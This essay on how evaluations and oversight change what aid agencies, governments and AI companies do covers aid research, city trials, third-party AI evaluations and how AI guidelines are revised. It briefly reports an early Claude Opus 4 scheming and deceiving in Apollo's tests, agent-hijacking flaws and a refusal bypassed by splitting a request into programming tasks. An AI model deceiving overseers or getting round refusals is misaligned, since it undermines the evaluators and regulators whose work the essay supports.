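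Small errors in updating can add up. In a simulation based on real studies of cash transfers, a typical participant who read six new studies would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points, while somebody who updated correctly would expect 4.1. The participant would also be too confident, with a 95 percent range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. Policymakers began with higher and more confident expectations than researchers, even though they knew the evidence less well. All three groups showed similar biases, so researchers were not clearly better at updating, though the groups were too small to rule out modest differences.

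The evidence also affected how participants allocated money. The researchers asked 308 of them to divide a sum between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice, drawn at random. Participants who saw results for cash transfers that were one percentage point higher gave cash transfers 7.1 percentage points more of the money. Those who saw wide confidence intervals gave them 8.4 points less, though the researchers roughly estimate that the cut would have been 14.5 points if participants had read the intervals correctly.

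Better presentation helped a little. Participants responded more to results when they also saw the range that contained the middle half of the estimates. In a separate experiment, 877 people recruited online could buy information of varying precision. Somebody who updated correctly would have paid about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least. Participants offered 22 and 17 when they saw confidence intervals, and 26 and 15 when they saw the equivalent sample sizes, so showing sample sizes reduced how much they undervalued precision but did not eliminate the problem.

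AI safety tests can combine both problems. If testers make 20 attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all 20 fail, the result is good news but very uncertain. A weakness that shows up in one attempt in 20 would go undetected in more than a third of such tests. Vivalt and Coville did not study officials who read these results, so it is only a guess that they would make the same mistakes. Even so, testers could easily print the number of attempts beside the result.

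### Mayors and city governments

The other two experiments took place in ordinary government, not aid. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations, and those results changed their beliefs. They valued studies with larger samples more, which fits the finding that people understand sample sizes better than confidence intervals. But they valued studies from rich and poor countries equally, although the difference might matter a good deal for some policies.

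In the other experiment, the researchers invited mayors to an information session at the annual convention of Brazil's municipalities. The mayors heard that letters reminding people to pay their taxes are cheap and effective, and took home a printed summary. Columbia Business School reports that, 15 to 24 months later, the session had raised the probability that a town was sending such letters by 10 percentage points, or 33 percent. This implies that about 30 in 100 towns would have sent them anyway, and that the session led about 10 of the other 70 to do so.

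That is a large effect for one talk and a leaflet. But a mayor can approve a reminder letter without a new law or a large budget, and hardly anyone in the town hall loses by it. Even so, most of the towns that were not already sending letters did not start after the talk, although the letters would bring in money. Organisations would presumably be less likely to follow advice that is expensive or embarrassing for them.

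*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, by Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos, follows 30 American cities that ran 73 randomised trials with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to the way governments communicate. A trial might compare two versions of a letter about an unpaid bill. These cities had even less excuse for ignoring the evidence, because they had produced it themselves. The researchers later asked which of the tested versions the cities were using, and found that they had adopted 27 percent of them.

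The best predictor of adoption was whether the city already sent the letter or message that the trial altered. The strength of the evidence and the main characteristics of the city predicted little. Cities adopted about two-thirds of the changes to existing communications, but only about one in eight of the new communications. The researchers' main explanation is inertia. If a city already posts a yearly bill, somebody is already responsible for posting it, and the better wording goes out with the next batch. A new letter needs somebody to take it on and a budget for postage after the trial ends. The cities did not assign trials to old and new communications at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap, but the World Bank's policy advice also did best when a revision was already under way.

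### What companies did after outside evaluations

AI companies say they value outside evaluations. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), for example, describes them as critical to strengthening safety. But there is no public action record that readers could use to check what the companies do with the findings. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Harvard's Belfer Center, 18 November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to reconstruct one from public documents.

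The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. They classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning that an identifiable model or developer had a problem that might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of the companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance.

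For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if the company had made a definite change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and had said publicly that it did so because of the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the findings, or 86 percent. They also documented effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

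The study is strong evidence that the public cannot see companies respond to findings, but weaker evidence that companies don't respond. Companies often hear about a finding before anyone else. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that evaluators will share their full findings with the developer's staff before publishing, as METR did in its pilots. One disclosure option it considers is to publish nothing, not even that an assessment took place. A company could fix a fault before publication and never mention the evaluator. It may have good reason to keep quiet, since a precise description of a repair can help attackers look for the next weakness.

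If companies had privately dealt with half of the 154 findings that have no documented response, the true response rate would be 102 in 179, or 57 percent. The public record doesn't rule out that rate or one close to the documented 14 percent.

Other features of the method could push the figure either way. Findings from August 2026 had at most a few months to draw a response before the study appeared, so companies may look slower than they are. Judging whether a response is proportionate also takes some discretion. The study could count only findings that evaluators were able to publish, and Stan (2026) reported in October, in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets. If companies prevented some adverse findings from being published, the 211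 in the study are an undercount, and the study can't show how companies responded to the rest.

The gap between the 14 percent and the 90 percent that Georgieva cited is not good evidence that the World Bank listens far better than AI companies do, because the two figures measure different things. The Bank's figure leaves out advice that managers rejected and counts progress on plans that managers wrote. The Belfer researchers counted every significant finding and accepted only changes that a company attributed to it. The Bank would have scored much lower on their test. Its advantage is that readers can find the recommendation, the reply and both sides' ratings, which lets them dispute how well it responds to advice.

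### Evaluations that led to a change

Some evaluations have led to publicly documented changes. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI systems, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that it had fixed both flaws within one business day.

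This was an easy case for the feedback cycle. The testers could demonstrate the attack, OpenAI had engineers whose job was to fix such faults, the repair cost little, and the company did not have to withdraw a product. Software companies have also had decades to get used to outsiders reporting security holes.

The case of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from the same year, is more ambiguous. Apollo Research tested an early version, found that it schemed and deceived people at high rates, and advised against deploying it. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, said that its own tests had found similar behaviour, and released a later version that it judged acceptable. Anthropic was candid in publishing the advice, but it already knew about the problem and was still training the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the advice changed anything.

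Among rule-makers, the clearest example is the state's audit of New York City's law on hiring software. The audit changed how the city enforces the law, or at least what the city promises to do, but not the law's text. The responsible department's new leaders may have wanted tougher enforcement anyway.

### What makes action more likely

The best-supported advice is to deliver a finding when somebody is about to make a related decision. Evidence for it comes from two quite different sources, the World Bank's policy recommendations and the American cities' letters. An evaluator of a rule on cyberattack tests could find out when the issuer will next revise its testing guidance and report two months before that. But evaluators who always follow the existing calendar will mostly adjust decisions that somebody else chose to take, and some findings are too serious to wait. For those, the issuer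 needs to have set in advance which results will force a decision.

Each finding also needs a named person who can decide what to do about it. The evidence for this is thinner, because none of the three experiments tested it. But in its latest review, covering 72 accepted recommendations from 28 evaluations, Independent Evaluation Group (2026) still asked the Bank to clarify who is accountable for each. The Bank's board is responsible for holding management to its promises, but it oversees too much to be a good owner for a single finding. In 2018 the chair of the relevant committee told Devex that it would keep its eyes open but could not follow the smaller details. In an AI company, the owner could be the executive who approves a model's release, because that person can also delay it.

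If companies had to reply publicly to evaluations by a deadline, readers would know when one had failed to respond. At present, a reader who finds no response can't tell whether the company fixed the fault, rejected the finding or never read the report. A company might have 60 days to state whether it accepts each finding and what it will change, and could withhold details that would help an attacker. No experiment shows that such replies lead to more action, and the World Bank's experience suggests that managers will learn to promise what they were going to do anyway. A company should therefore be free to reject a finding and give its reasons, since this tells the public more than an acceptance that leads only to a workshop.

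Somebody other than the company should test whether the change worked. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a company document its corrections and its reasons for them, after which the outside verifier tests the system again in the settings where people use it and checks that the repair has not caused related faults. Suppose evaluators needed 40 hours to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and the company responded by adding a filter. The company could truthfully report that it had installed the filter, but evaluators with the same skills would have to try again with new phrasings to find out whether getting that help now takes 400 hours or 45.

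## How much discretion to give the people who carry out a programme or a rule

An evaluator's finding can take years to change what an agency does, while the people doing the work could often act sooner if their rules let them. In the measles programme, the nurse knows that the refrigerator fails every April and could move the vaccine to a hotel with a generator for the month. But staff in another district once sold their stock, so the donor requires all vaccine to stay in registered clinics, which makes theft harder but leaves the vaccine to spoil every April.

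*Discretion* is the freedom to decide without asking for approval. How much of it to allow depends partly on numbers that agencies rarely have. Suppose 100 districts each receive 12,000 doses a year, and a strict rule causes 1,000 of them, a month's supply, to spoil in every district. The rule then wastes 100,000 doses a year. If the donor drops it and staff in five districts sell their whole stock, the programme loses only 60,000 doses. If staff in nine districts do so, it loses 108,000, and keeping the rule would have been better. But a donor is likely to hear about 60,000 stolen doses from an auditor or a newspaper, while 100,000 spoiled doses look like bad luck. This gives donors a reason to keep strict rules even when the rules waste more doses than they save.

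Control also affects what staff know. Some of the nurse's knowledge is *soft information*, which nobody else can verify, such as a feeling that a village leader won't keep a promise to help. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued that people who cannot use such information have no reason to collect it. One USAID employee said that few colleagues learned much about life outside the embassy walls because they had no way to use that knowledge.

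### Natsios's argument about measurement

Andrew Natsios, who ran USAID in the early 2000s, complained in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010) that the auditors, lawyers and contracts officers who enforced Washington's rules had come to dominate the agency. Staff faced penalties for breaking a reporting rule, but none for failing to talk to local officials about reform.

Natsios's best-known claim is that the programmes that are easiest to measure are the least "transformational", meaning they do the least to change how a country works. An aid agency can count the children it vaccinates, and its own contractors control the result. Building a health ministry that can vaccinate children without help takes many years and depends on local leaders. Natsios argued that pressure to produce figures quickly moved money from institutions to services. Health rose from about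 6 percent of American foreign aid in 1995 to nearly 30 percent in 2008. Programmes for good government and the rule of law received 8 percent in 2009, or 4 percent excluding Iraq and Afghanistan.

This is an experienced official's argument, not a research finding. Natsios did not measure how transformational different programmes were, and health spending could have grown for other reasons, such as the AIDS epidemic. One of the essay's own examples also suggests a narrower claim, that building an institution can produce measurable results, but too late for anyone who wants figures within a year. When USAID began planning a network of health clinics in Afghanistan in 2001, its staff warned that measurable results would take six or seven years. By 2008, deaths among children under five had fallen by 26 percent. This example supports the narrower claim only if the clinics caused much of that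 fall.

The burden of measurement is better documented. The OECD's 2016 review of American aid found that USAID used about 200 standard indicators, recently cut from 500, along with many custom ones. According to *Standard Foreign Assistance Indicators*, by the State Department and USAID, the two bodies adopted common indicators because each had tracked its own, and these were hard to combine into a single picture. But the OECD's summary of the review, *The DAC's main findings and recommendations* (2016), called the system complex and burdensome. It concluded that excessive reporting encouraged staff to focus on compliance and made the results less useful for decisions and learning.

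### Honig's comparison of nine agencies

*When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig 2018) provides the main statistical evidence that control can hurt performance. Honig collected nine aid agencies' ratings of the overall success of 9,312 of their own projects, carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013, and converted the ratings to a six-point scale. The agencies included the World Bank, the European Commission and Britain's DFID.

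Honig used the State Fragility Index to measure how unpredictable each country was. The index combines information on security, government, the economy and social conditions, and a higher score means a more fragile state. In 2014 Armenia scored 7 and Nigeria 17.

Autonomy was harder to measure, because no survey had asked how much freedom agencies gave their field staff. Honig built a scale from 0 to 1 out of five indicators that donors and recipient governments had already reported. Two reflect political pressure on the agency: how closely its spending matched its forecasts, and the share of its aid that recipients had to spend on the donor country's goods. The other three show whether the agency handed control to the recipient government, for example by using its accounting and purchasing systems. Honig assumed that an agency willing to trust governments would also trust its own staff.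 As a check, 28 aid experts rated how far each agency's field offices could make important decisions, and their ratings matched the scale fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73.

In Honig's basic model, each extra point of country fragility lowers a project's predicted rating by 0.170 minus 0.205 times the agency's autonomy score. The drop is about 0.055 points for the European Commission, the least autonomous agency in the data (0.56), and about 0.006 for DFID, the most autonomous (0.80). In a country like Nigeria, which is ten points more fragile than one like Armenia, the Commission's predicted rating is therefore more than half a point lower and DFID's about 0.06 lower.

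The model shows only that autonomous agencies' ratings hold up better in fragile countries, relative to each agency's own average, than those of less autonomous agencies. It does not show that DFID's projects were better than the Commission's, because the two agencies may rate similar projects differently. The effect also shrinks by about half, and becomes less certain, when Honig compares only projects in the same country and sector.

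### Why self-rated success does not ruin the result

Many of the ratings came from the agencies themselves, and project teams tend to rate their own work generously. This matters less than it would in a ranking of agencies, because Honig's model compares each agency only with itself, so constant generosity cancels out. If a strict agency rates its average project 4.0 in stable countries and 3.5 in fragile ones, and a generous agency adds a point to every rating, giving 5.0 and 4.5, both show a fall of half a point.

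The ratings fell as countries became more fragile, which would be hard to explain if they were meaningless. The main result hardly changed when Honig separated the ratings given by project staff, agencies' evaluation departments and outside contractors. Honig also scored about a dozen World Bank projects from their archived papers without knowing the Bank's ratings, and no score differed from the Bank's by more than one point.

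Generosity in rating would distort the result if it varied with both the agency's autonomy and the country's fragility. Staff at a trusted agency might be most generous in war zones, where nobody can visit the project. DFID's ratings would then stay high there because its staff rated generously. Controlling for who did the rating makes this less likely but cannot rule it out, since outside evaluators in a war zone may also rely on what staff tell them.

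A more serious weakness is that the 9,312 projects come from only nine agencies, and DFID's autonomy score is far from the others, which all lie between 0.56 and 0.68. Honig's separate estimates for those eight agencies show no clear pattern. The Asian Development Bank, one of the more autonomous, has the steepest fall in ratings, and the European Commission has one of the gentler ones. The full model uses more information than this comparison, but much of the evidence seems to rest on DFID. Anything else unusual about DFID, such as the quality of its staff, could be part of the explanation.

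The data also leave out the ten least autonomous agencies. USAID scored 0.36, ranking 30th of the 33 agencies Honig could score, and is not among the nine in the data. The study therefore cannot show how USAID's ratings change as countries become more fragile.

### Two ways to help South African towns

Honig used case studies to compare USAID and DFID. In the mid-2000s both agencies wanted South African municipalities to manage their money and services better, and both hired contractors to do the work.

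USAID's contractors mostly gave training sessions. A trainer arrived on an agreed day, taught a topic such as debt management, and counted the people in the room. The project reached its targets and the counts were honest, but one person involved described them as "bums on seats". A trainer told Honig that municipal staff sometimes said they had no time for the session, and that the trainers had no authority over them. Honig also reports in *The Power of Letting Go* (2019) that one long-serving municipal manager could not remember USAID, although it had given the municipality training and an adviser.

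DFID paid advisers to live in the municipalities, usually for two or three years. The project's terms, quoted in the lecture slides *Navigation by Judgment* (Honig, 2019), required the advisers to assess the situation and write a work plan, then report on their progress every month and every quarter. DFID still demanded reports, but the advisers chose the goals they reported on. Some municipalities changed how they worked and others did not. The national government later used the project as a model for its own.

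The two projects differed in more than discretion. An adviser who stays for two years gives a town far more help than a visitor who stays for a day, and might have done better even with a strict list of tasks. Honig responds that USAID's need for countable results pushed it towards training in the first place. That is plausible, because USAID had to satisfy Congress, which by one estimate had specified how to spend almost three-quarters of the 2005 foreign operations budget. USAID later placed some advisers in municipalities, reportedly because South African officials had seen DFID's advisers do better, but USAID's advisers had to report meetings held and guidelines drafted.

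### Where tight control does better

The same research also covers USAID's and DFID's work on HIV in South Africa, where one aim was to stop mothers passing the virus to their babies. Here, however, USAID's focus on outputs was highly successful and DFID's open-ended approach failed, according to Devpolicy Blog's *A new perspective on aid delivery* (2018), because DFID did not concentrate on delivering a simple treatment.

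Researchers already knew that antiretroviral drugs given at the right time prevent most HIV infections passed from mother to child. The number of women treated was therefore a good guide to the number of babies protected, and clinics had little to gain from inventing their own methods. Under those conditions, discretion mainly adds opportunities for mistakes. Nurses likewise should not decide what temperature is safe for a vaccine, although they may know better than the donor which families will not come to the clinic unless somebody visits them.

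Honig's later work, covering more than 14,000 projects, found that the advantage of autonomy was mostly in work that is hard for outsiders to verify. It appeared in projects to improve transport management, for example, but not in projects to build roads. Even for hard-to-verify work, Honig considers discretion a second-best method, for use when targets would do more damage than mistaken judgement.

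### Problem-driven iterative adaptation

*Problem-driven iterative adaptation* (PDIA), the proposed remedy for form without function, is a method of reform that relies on officials' discretion. Officials choose a local problem, such as late payments to schools, and get their superiors' permission to experiment. They try something small, look at the result within weeks, and adjust. They also involve many of the people whose cooperation they need, so that the reform does not depend on a few specialists. According to *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2012), quick feedback replaces the long wait for an evaluation at the end of a project.

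The evidence is encouraging but weak. In a review of the research, *Problem-driven iterative approaches and wider governance reform*, Rao (2014) reports that successful reforms have mostly followed these principles, often without using the name. This does not show that the principles caused the success, because failed reforms may have followed them just as often. A researcher would have to study both successful and failed reforms to find out whether the principles made a difference.

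Building State Capability, the Harvard programme that promotes the method, has also published case studies. In one, a city whose rubbish collection had not kept up with its population used PDIA for two years, collected rubbish more efficiently, and got its departments to work together in a new way. Other cases come from Mozambique and Indonesia. The programme's notes include sections on what its staff struggled with, which makes them more credible than ordinary publicity. But the people who developed the method also chose which cases to write about, and the city might have improved its rubbish collection without PDIA.

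### Collaborating, learning and adapting

USAID tried to bring similar habits into a large agency through its "collaborating, learning and adapting" approach. Staff were to coordinate with others working on the same problem, regularly review what they had learned, and change their projects accordingly. The OECD called it an ambitious attempt and a clear commitment to learning, but found the tools complex and overlapping, and their introduction uneven.

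USAID promoted adaptive management with its own evidence. Oxfam's development blog quoted the agency's claims, including that organisations with more adaptive leadership perform better, and noted that it helps reformers when a donor's own publications support them. Part of the evidence came from a competition in which teams submitted examples of the approach, and teams probably enter their successes more readily than their failures. USAID also cited a review of more than 100 dialogue projects paid for by the US Institute of Peace, a body that Congress funds to help prevent conflict, which found that successful projects tended to manage adaptively. This is better evidence because the review covered more than a few chosen stories, but people who know how a project turned out may describe changes of plan as adaptation if it succeeded and as confusion if it failed.

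The approach also had to work inside an agency with little freedom to adapt. According to Brookings' *OECD peer review of US foreign assistance commends progress*, OECD reviewers who visited Malawi and South Africa found that USAID's offices could not respond well to local needs because presidential initiatives and Congress had already determined how the money would be spent. For example, staff might learn that a town needed engineers more than nurses but have a budget only for nurses.

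Staff who are formally given more discretion may still not use it. DFID introduced "Smart Rules" to give its field staff more flexibility, while making one named officer responsible for each project. Honig (2020), in *Managing Better*, suggests that these officers avoided risks to protect themselves, so much of the new freedom went unused. This is Honig's impression from conversations, not a measured result.

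Many people who impose the controls know about these problems. A World Bank director told Honig that setting targets did not produce the desired results, but that targets were the only way available to steer the institution. Honig's alternative is to ask staff to explain their decisions and to judge the explanation. Ruth Levine, who oversaw development grants at the Hewlett Foundation, looked at how well her staff had thought through the risks and possibilities of a grant, not at whether she would have made the same one. This approach requires managers who know the work, and Honig accepts that some people will abuse the trust.

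### Detailed rules and broad duties for AI

Writers of AI guidelines face the same choice. A detailed rule might require a developer to ask each new model 500 listed questions about cyberattacks and report how many it answers. A regulator can check compliance in an afternoon, but within a year the questions may have leaked or attackers may have moved on to other methods. A broad duty would require the developer to take reasonable steps to prevent its models from helping attackers. That wording could last for decades, but experts may disagree about what is reasonable.

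Honig's results suggest giving more discretion where conditions change quickly and outsiders cannot easily check the work. Applying them to AI is an analogy, since the study measured state fragility, not the pace of technological change. Some evidence suggests the pattern also holds outside aid. Honig cites a study by Aghion and colleagues of private firms in 11 countries during the Great Recession, which found that in the hardest-hit industries, firms that left more decisions to local plant managers did better than centralised ones.

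Different parts of one AI rule may need different amounts of discretion. The examples below are suggestions.

| Task | Can an outsider check it? | How fast does the right method change? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a serious incident | Easily | Slowly | A fixed deadline and form |
| Protecting a model from theft | Partly | Fairly fast | A technical list that the regulator can update |
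| Testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks | Partly | Fast | A fixed set of tests, plus time for testers to follow their own leads |
| Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Hardly | Fast | The regulator's judgement, with published reasons |

For the cyberattack tests, a government institute with 100 hours for each model might spend 70 on standard questions, so that it can compare models, and leave 30 unplanned. A tester who notices that a model refuses a request in English but answers it when it is split into small programming tasks could use the unplanned hours to investigate. If the institute judged its testers only by how many standard questions they completed, they would have a reason to ignore what they noticed. The institute could instead ask them to record what they tried in the unplanned hours and why.

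Legislators can also put a duty in the statute and the technical details in an annex that the regulator may update. The EU's AI Act does this for its computing threshold and its list of high-risk uses, although the European Parliament or the member states' governments can object to the Commission's changes. Aid laws differ in how much detail they contain. America's main foreign aid act runs to 384 pages with its amendments, while Britain's comparable laws take up fewer than 40.

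DFID's Smart Rules suggest that a regulator with the power to update an annex will not necessarily use it. Officials who expect blame for every change will leave an old threshold in place. The updates they do make may also be bad. Aid field staff can come to serve the interests of the people around them, and an official who hopes to work for an AI company may find its arguments for less strict requirements persuasive. Publishing the reasons for each change would make such influence easier to notice. A legislature can also make it harder to loosen a requirement than to tighten one.

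### The objection from commercial interest

Honig's case for discretion assumes that staff want roughly what their agency wants. Honig says aid workers largely do, and that controls often stop them from doing what they believe would help. AI developers also have commercial interests, which can sway even staff who worry about AI's dangers, as the pressure Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic suggests.

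The closest aid comparison is therefore the private contractor, not the field officer. *Book Review* (Green, 2018), an account of Honig's book and its London launch, reports that Honig thought contracting out worked against discretion because a contract needs fixed terms that a court can enforce. Honig asked how a donor could know that a contractor would use its judgement and not simply maximise profit. Two possible answers were to look at the contractor's record and to have donor and contractor staff work in the same place.

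Discretion can work even when for-profit contractors have it, as they did in DFID's fairly successful project in South Africa. But DFID wanted the towns to improve, and the contractors did not lose money when the towns did. An AI company can lose money when it finds that its own model is dangerous. The aid evidence therefore supports trusting a regulator's own testers and inspectors much more strongly than it supports trusting the companies they inspect.

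Regulators still need not dictate every method to companies. Detailed rules can go out of date and encourage paperwork, and developers know more about their models than regulators do. A regulator could let companies choose the method but judge the result itself. For example, it could hire a skilled team and require that the team fail to get blocked information out of a model within 100 hours. The developer could then use filters, retraining or anything else that works. This resembles the South African HIV programme, where the target was close to what the agency wanted.

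Some results, such as whether a model hides what it can do, are too hard to test that way. For these, a regulator could ask the developer to propose and explain a method, which the regulator's own experts would have to approve before the release. Embedded evaluators could help, as donor staff do when they share an office with a contractor, because they see what the company's researchers see but don't depend on the model's sales. The regulator would need to hire people who can tell a good explanation from one that only sounds good, and those people could earn more at the companies whose plans they review.

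## When a guideline is revised: fixed dates, triggers and the speed of evidence

Staff with discretion can work around a bad rule for a while, but eventually its issuer has to change it. Aid agencies have often made such changes late. In June 2015, 95 World Bank projects had run for more than three years without a mid-term review, against the Bank's own guidance. According to the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), 27 percent of the investment projects that closed in the previous three years had their mid-term review in the third quarter of the project's life. In IEG's workshops with fictional projects, staff whose projects were badly designed tended to discover the problem at the mid-term review, when it was too late to fix.

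Getting a change approved takes more time. On one project in Zambia, staff spotted the problems quickly but needed almost two years to formally change the project's plan, which the Bank calls *restructuring*. In some countries the parliament or the president has to agree. In a sample of 144 closed projects, teams had delayed or missed a restructuring in 22 percent of the unsuccessful ones and 13 percent of the successful ones, so slowness probably explains only some of the failures.

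*Neither Too Little, nor Too Late* (Martin, Leguia Alegria and Han, 2026) compared restructured World Bank projects with similar ones that had not yet restructured. Ratings rose after a restructuring and stayed higher. Early changes had longer-lasting effects than late ones, and changes to a project's objectives had larger effects than minor adjustments. In the World Bank's *Why detours improve development outcomes*, Han and Martin, who directs the Bank's outcomes department, recommend that teams hold earlier checkpoints with clear decision rules.

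However, project teams produce the ratings and can raise them by choosing easier objectives. If the measles programme lowers its target from 85 to 70 percent of children immune, it becomes more likely to be rated a success even if it immunises no more children. Changes to objectives had the largest effects in the study, and they could also inflate ratings the most. The advice to act early is sensible, but the study cannot show how much of the improvement benefited anyone outside the Bank.

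### Faster tests inside a running programme

Impact studies often report later still. According to *Test, learn, adapt*, a post by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, some take years, and their findings arrive after the decisions they could have informed. The World Bank, for example, decided to expand the Bangladesh nutrition project before anyone had evaluated it.

Evaluation need not slow a project down. Legovini, Di Maro and Piza examined 100 impact evaluations and 1,135 World Bank projects in *Impact Evaluation Helps Deliver Development Projects*. They found that projects with an evaluation kept closer to schedule, and that the gap between planned and actual spending was half as large. Planning a study may force a team to settle its timetable, but well-organised teams may also be more willing to host one.

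A quicker approach is to compare variations within a programme, also known as *A/B testing*. Pritchett, Samji and Hammer (2012), in *It's All About MeE*, proposed doing this routinely, adding "experiential learning" to monitoring and evaluation. For example, the health ministry could pick 1,000 families at random and remind them of the next clinic day by text message, while village leaders remind another 1,000. If 78 percent of the first group come within a month and 72 percent of the second, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the ministry can switch everyone to text messages. Such tests produce results in weeks or months, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

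The ministry gets its results faster but learns less. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Introduction to Rapid-Fire Operational Testing for Social Programs* describes these tests as comparing related interventions on a single immediate outcome. The ministry would not learn whether fewer children die, or whether the extra families would have come a month later anyway. It also would not learn whether the programme is worth running, because both groups are in it. J-PAL therefore considers studies of intermediate outcomes a complement to long-term impact studies, not a replacement.

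IDinsight, which evaluates social programmes, has proposed a cycle for evaluating AI products. After checking that the product works, evaluators do one impact study, then use A/B tests as the product changes. They repeat the impact study once the product, its users or the world has changed enough to justify the cost. A body that issues AI guidelines has too few developers to randomly assign them to different rules. But a developer could randomly assign users to two versions of a safeguard, or an institute could give its testers two versions of a test to see which exposes more faults.

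### How much AI changes between reviews

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need. If the trend continues, this length will grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) in *m* months.

| Time between reviews | Growth in task length | A schedule with this interval |
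|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | Anthropic's tests of its models until October 2024 |
| 6 months | 3-fold | The longest gap Anthropic now allows between risk reports |
| 1 year | 10-fold | Developers' reviews of their frameworks under California's law |
| 2 years | 100-fold | Canada's reviews of its directive on automated decisions |

These figures don't mean that AI becomes 100 times more dangerous in two years. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so they are weak evidence of how well a model persuades people or guides work in a biology laboratory. A model that succeeds half the time may still be too unreliable to work alone. The measure also leaves out safeguards, which may improve too, and the trend could slow.

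The growth rate matters most for rules about what models can do, such as capability thresholds and lists of test questions. A deadline for reporting serious incidents can stay the same for years.

Evidence goes out of date at the same rate. If researchers take nine months to plan, run and analyse a trial, the length of the tasks that the newest models can complete grows almost sixfold in that time. Anthropic's laboratory study of biological risks had this problem. Reviewing the rule more often would not have helped, because each review would have relied on the same outdated trial. An issuer can start studies before it needs the answers, or act on weaker evidence and check it later.

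### Four rules for deciding when to revise

An issuer can set a date or a trigger for revising a guideline, let it expire unless someone renews it, or amend it whenever there seems to be a reason.

Canada set fixed dates for reviewing its directive on automated decisions, which covers software that federal departments use to make decisions about people or to help officials make them. The directive took effect in April 2019, and the government planned to review it every six months. That schedule would have meant eight reviews by April 2023, when the government completed the third. It then lengthened the interval to two years and let its chief information officer call for extra reviews. The next amendments came in June 2025, roughly on time. A two-year schedule that officials keep is probably better than a six-month one that they miss, though a lot could change between reviews.

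Anthropic also missed a deadline. Its first policy required tests of its models every three months, and in October 2024 it admitted that it had finished the latest round three days late. It said the extra days had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months. The delay was minor, but in both cases the issuer responded to a missed deadline by relaxing it.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. From 2027, the state's technology department must also advise each year on whether the law's definitions, including the definition of which models it covers, still fit the evidence. But Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate compliance framework, so the duty to justify changes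 may not apply to the better-known policy that critics argue about.

Politicians can intervene before a scheduled review. NIST promised a formal review of its AI Risk Management Framework by 2028, but the White House asked for changes in 2025. Deadlines can also be missed or postponed. The European Union published its code of practice in July 2025, two months late. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were not ready.

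The Commission initially wanted a trigger, with the duties beginning some months after it confirmed that the standards were available, and no later than December 2027 for most high-risk uses or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and the member states' governments preferred to make those two dates fixed, which is easier for companies to plan around. The missing standards were a real obstacle, as anyone could verify, but they may not have been the only reason for the delay, since many companies had lobbied for one.

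The EU's code of practice combines a date with triggers. Developers that sign its safety chapter must reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that a framework has become inadequate or that they are not following it. A serious incident could give them such grounds. They must also log how and why they changed the framework. This rule is better than a date alone, because developers cannot wait for the annual reassessment after something goes wrong. Its weakness is that developers decide for themselves whether the grounds are reasonable, and they have the same reasons to say no as a World Bank team leader deciding whether to flag a project.

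Utah's 2024 AI law was set to expire in May 2025 unless legislators acted. They extended it to July 2027 and, in the same session, narrowed the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. An expiry date forces a decision, but it also helps opponents of a rule, who only have to delay the vote. The EU has a much weaker version. The Commission's power to amend parts of the AI Act lasts five years and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the governments object, so nobody has to consider whether it has worked.

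Canadian officials cited problems with applying the directive, the European Commission cited missing standards, and the White House objected to what it considered ideological bias. None of these reasons rests on a measurement of whether the rule had prevented harm. Nobody could yet have measured this for the AI Act's high-risk duties, because the EU postponed them before they began.

### Nine versions of one policy

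Anthropic amends its Responsible Scaling Policy whenever it sees a reason to. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions published since September 2023. Version 3.4, from July 2026, was still the newest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. The entries in the table's last column are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes | Stricter or looser? |
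|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; fewer fixed testing methods; a new threshold for AI research | Both |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new threshold for help with states' weapons programmes; no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Both |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
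| 3.0 | February 2026 | No commitment to pause; new risk reports and public safety goals | Looser on limits, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer research threshold; a reminder that Anthropic may still choose to pause | About the same |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A redefined threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Hard to tell |
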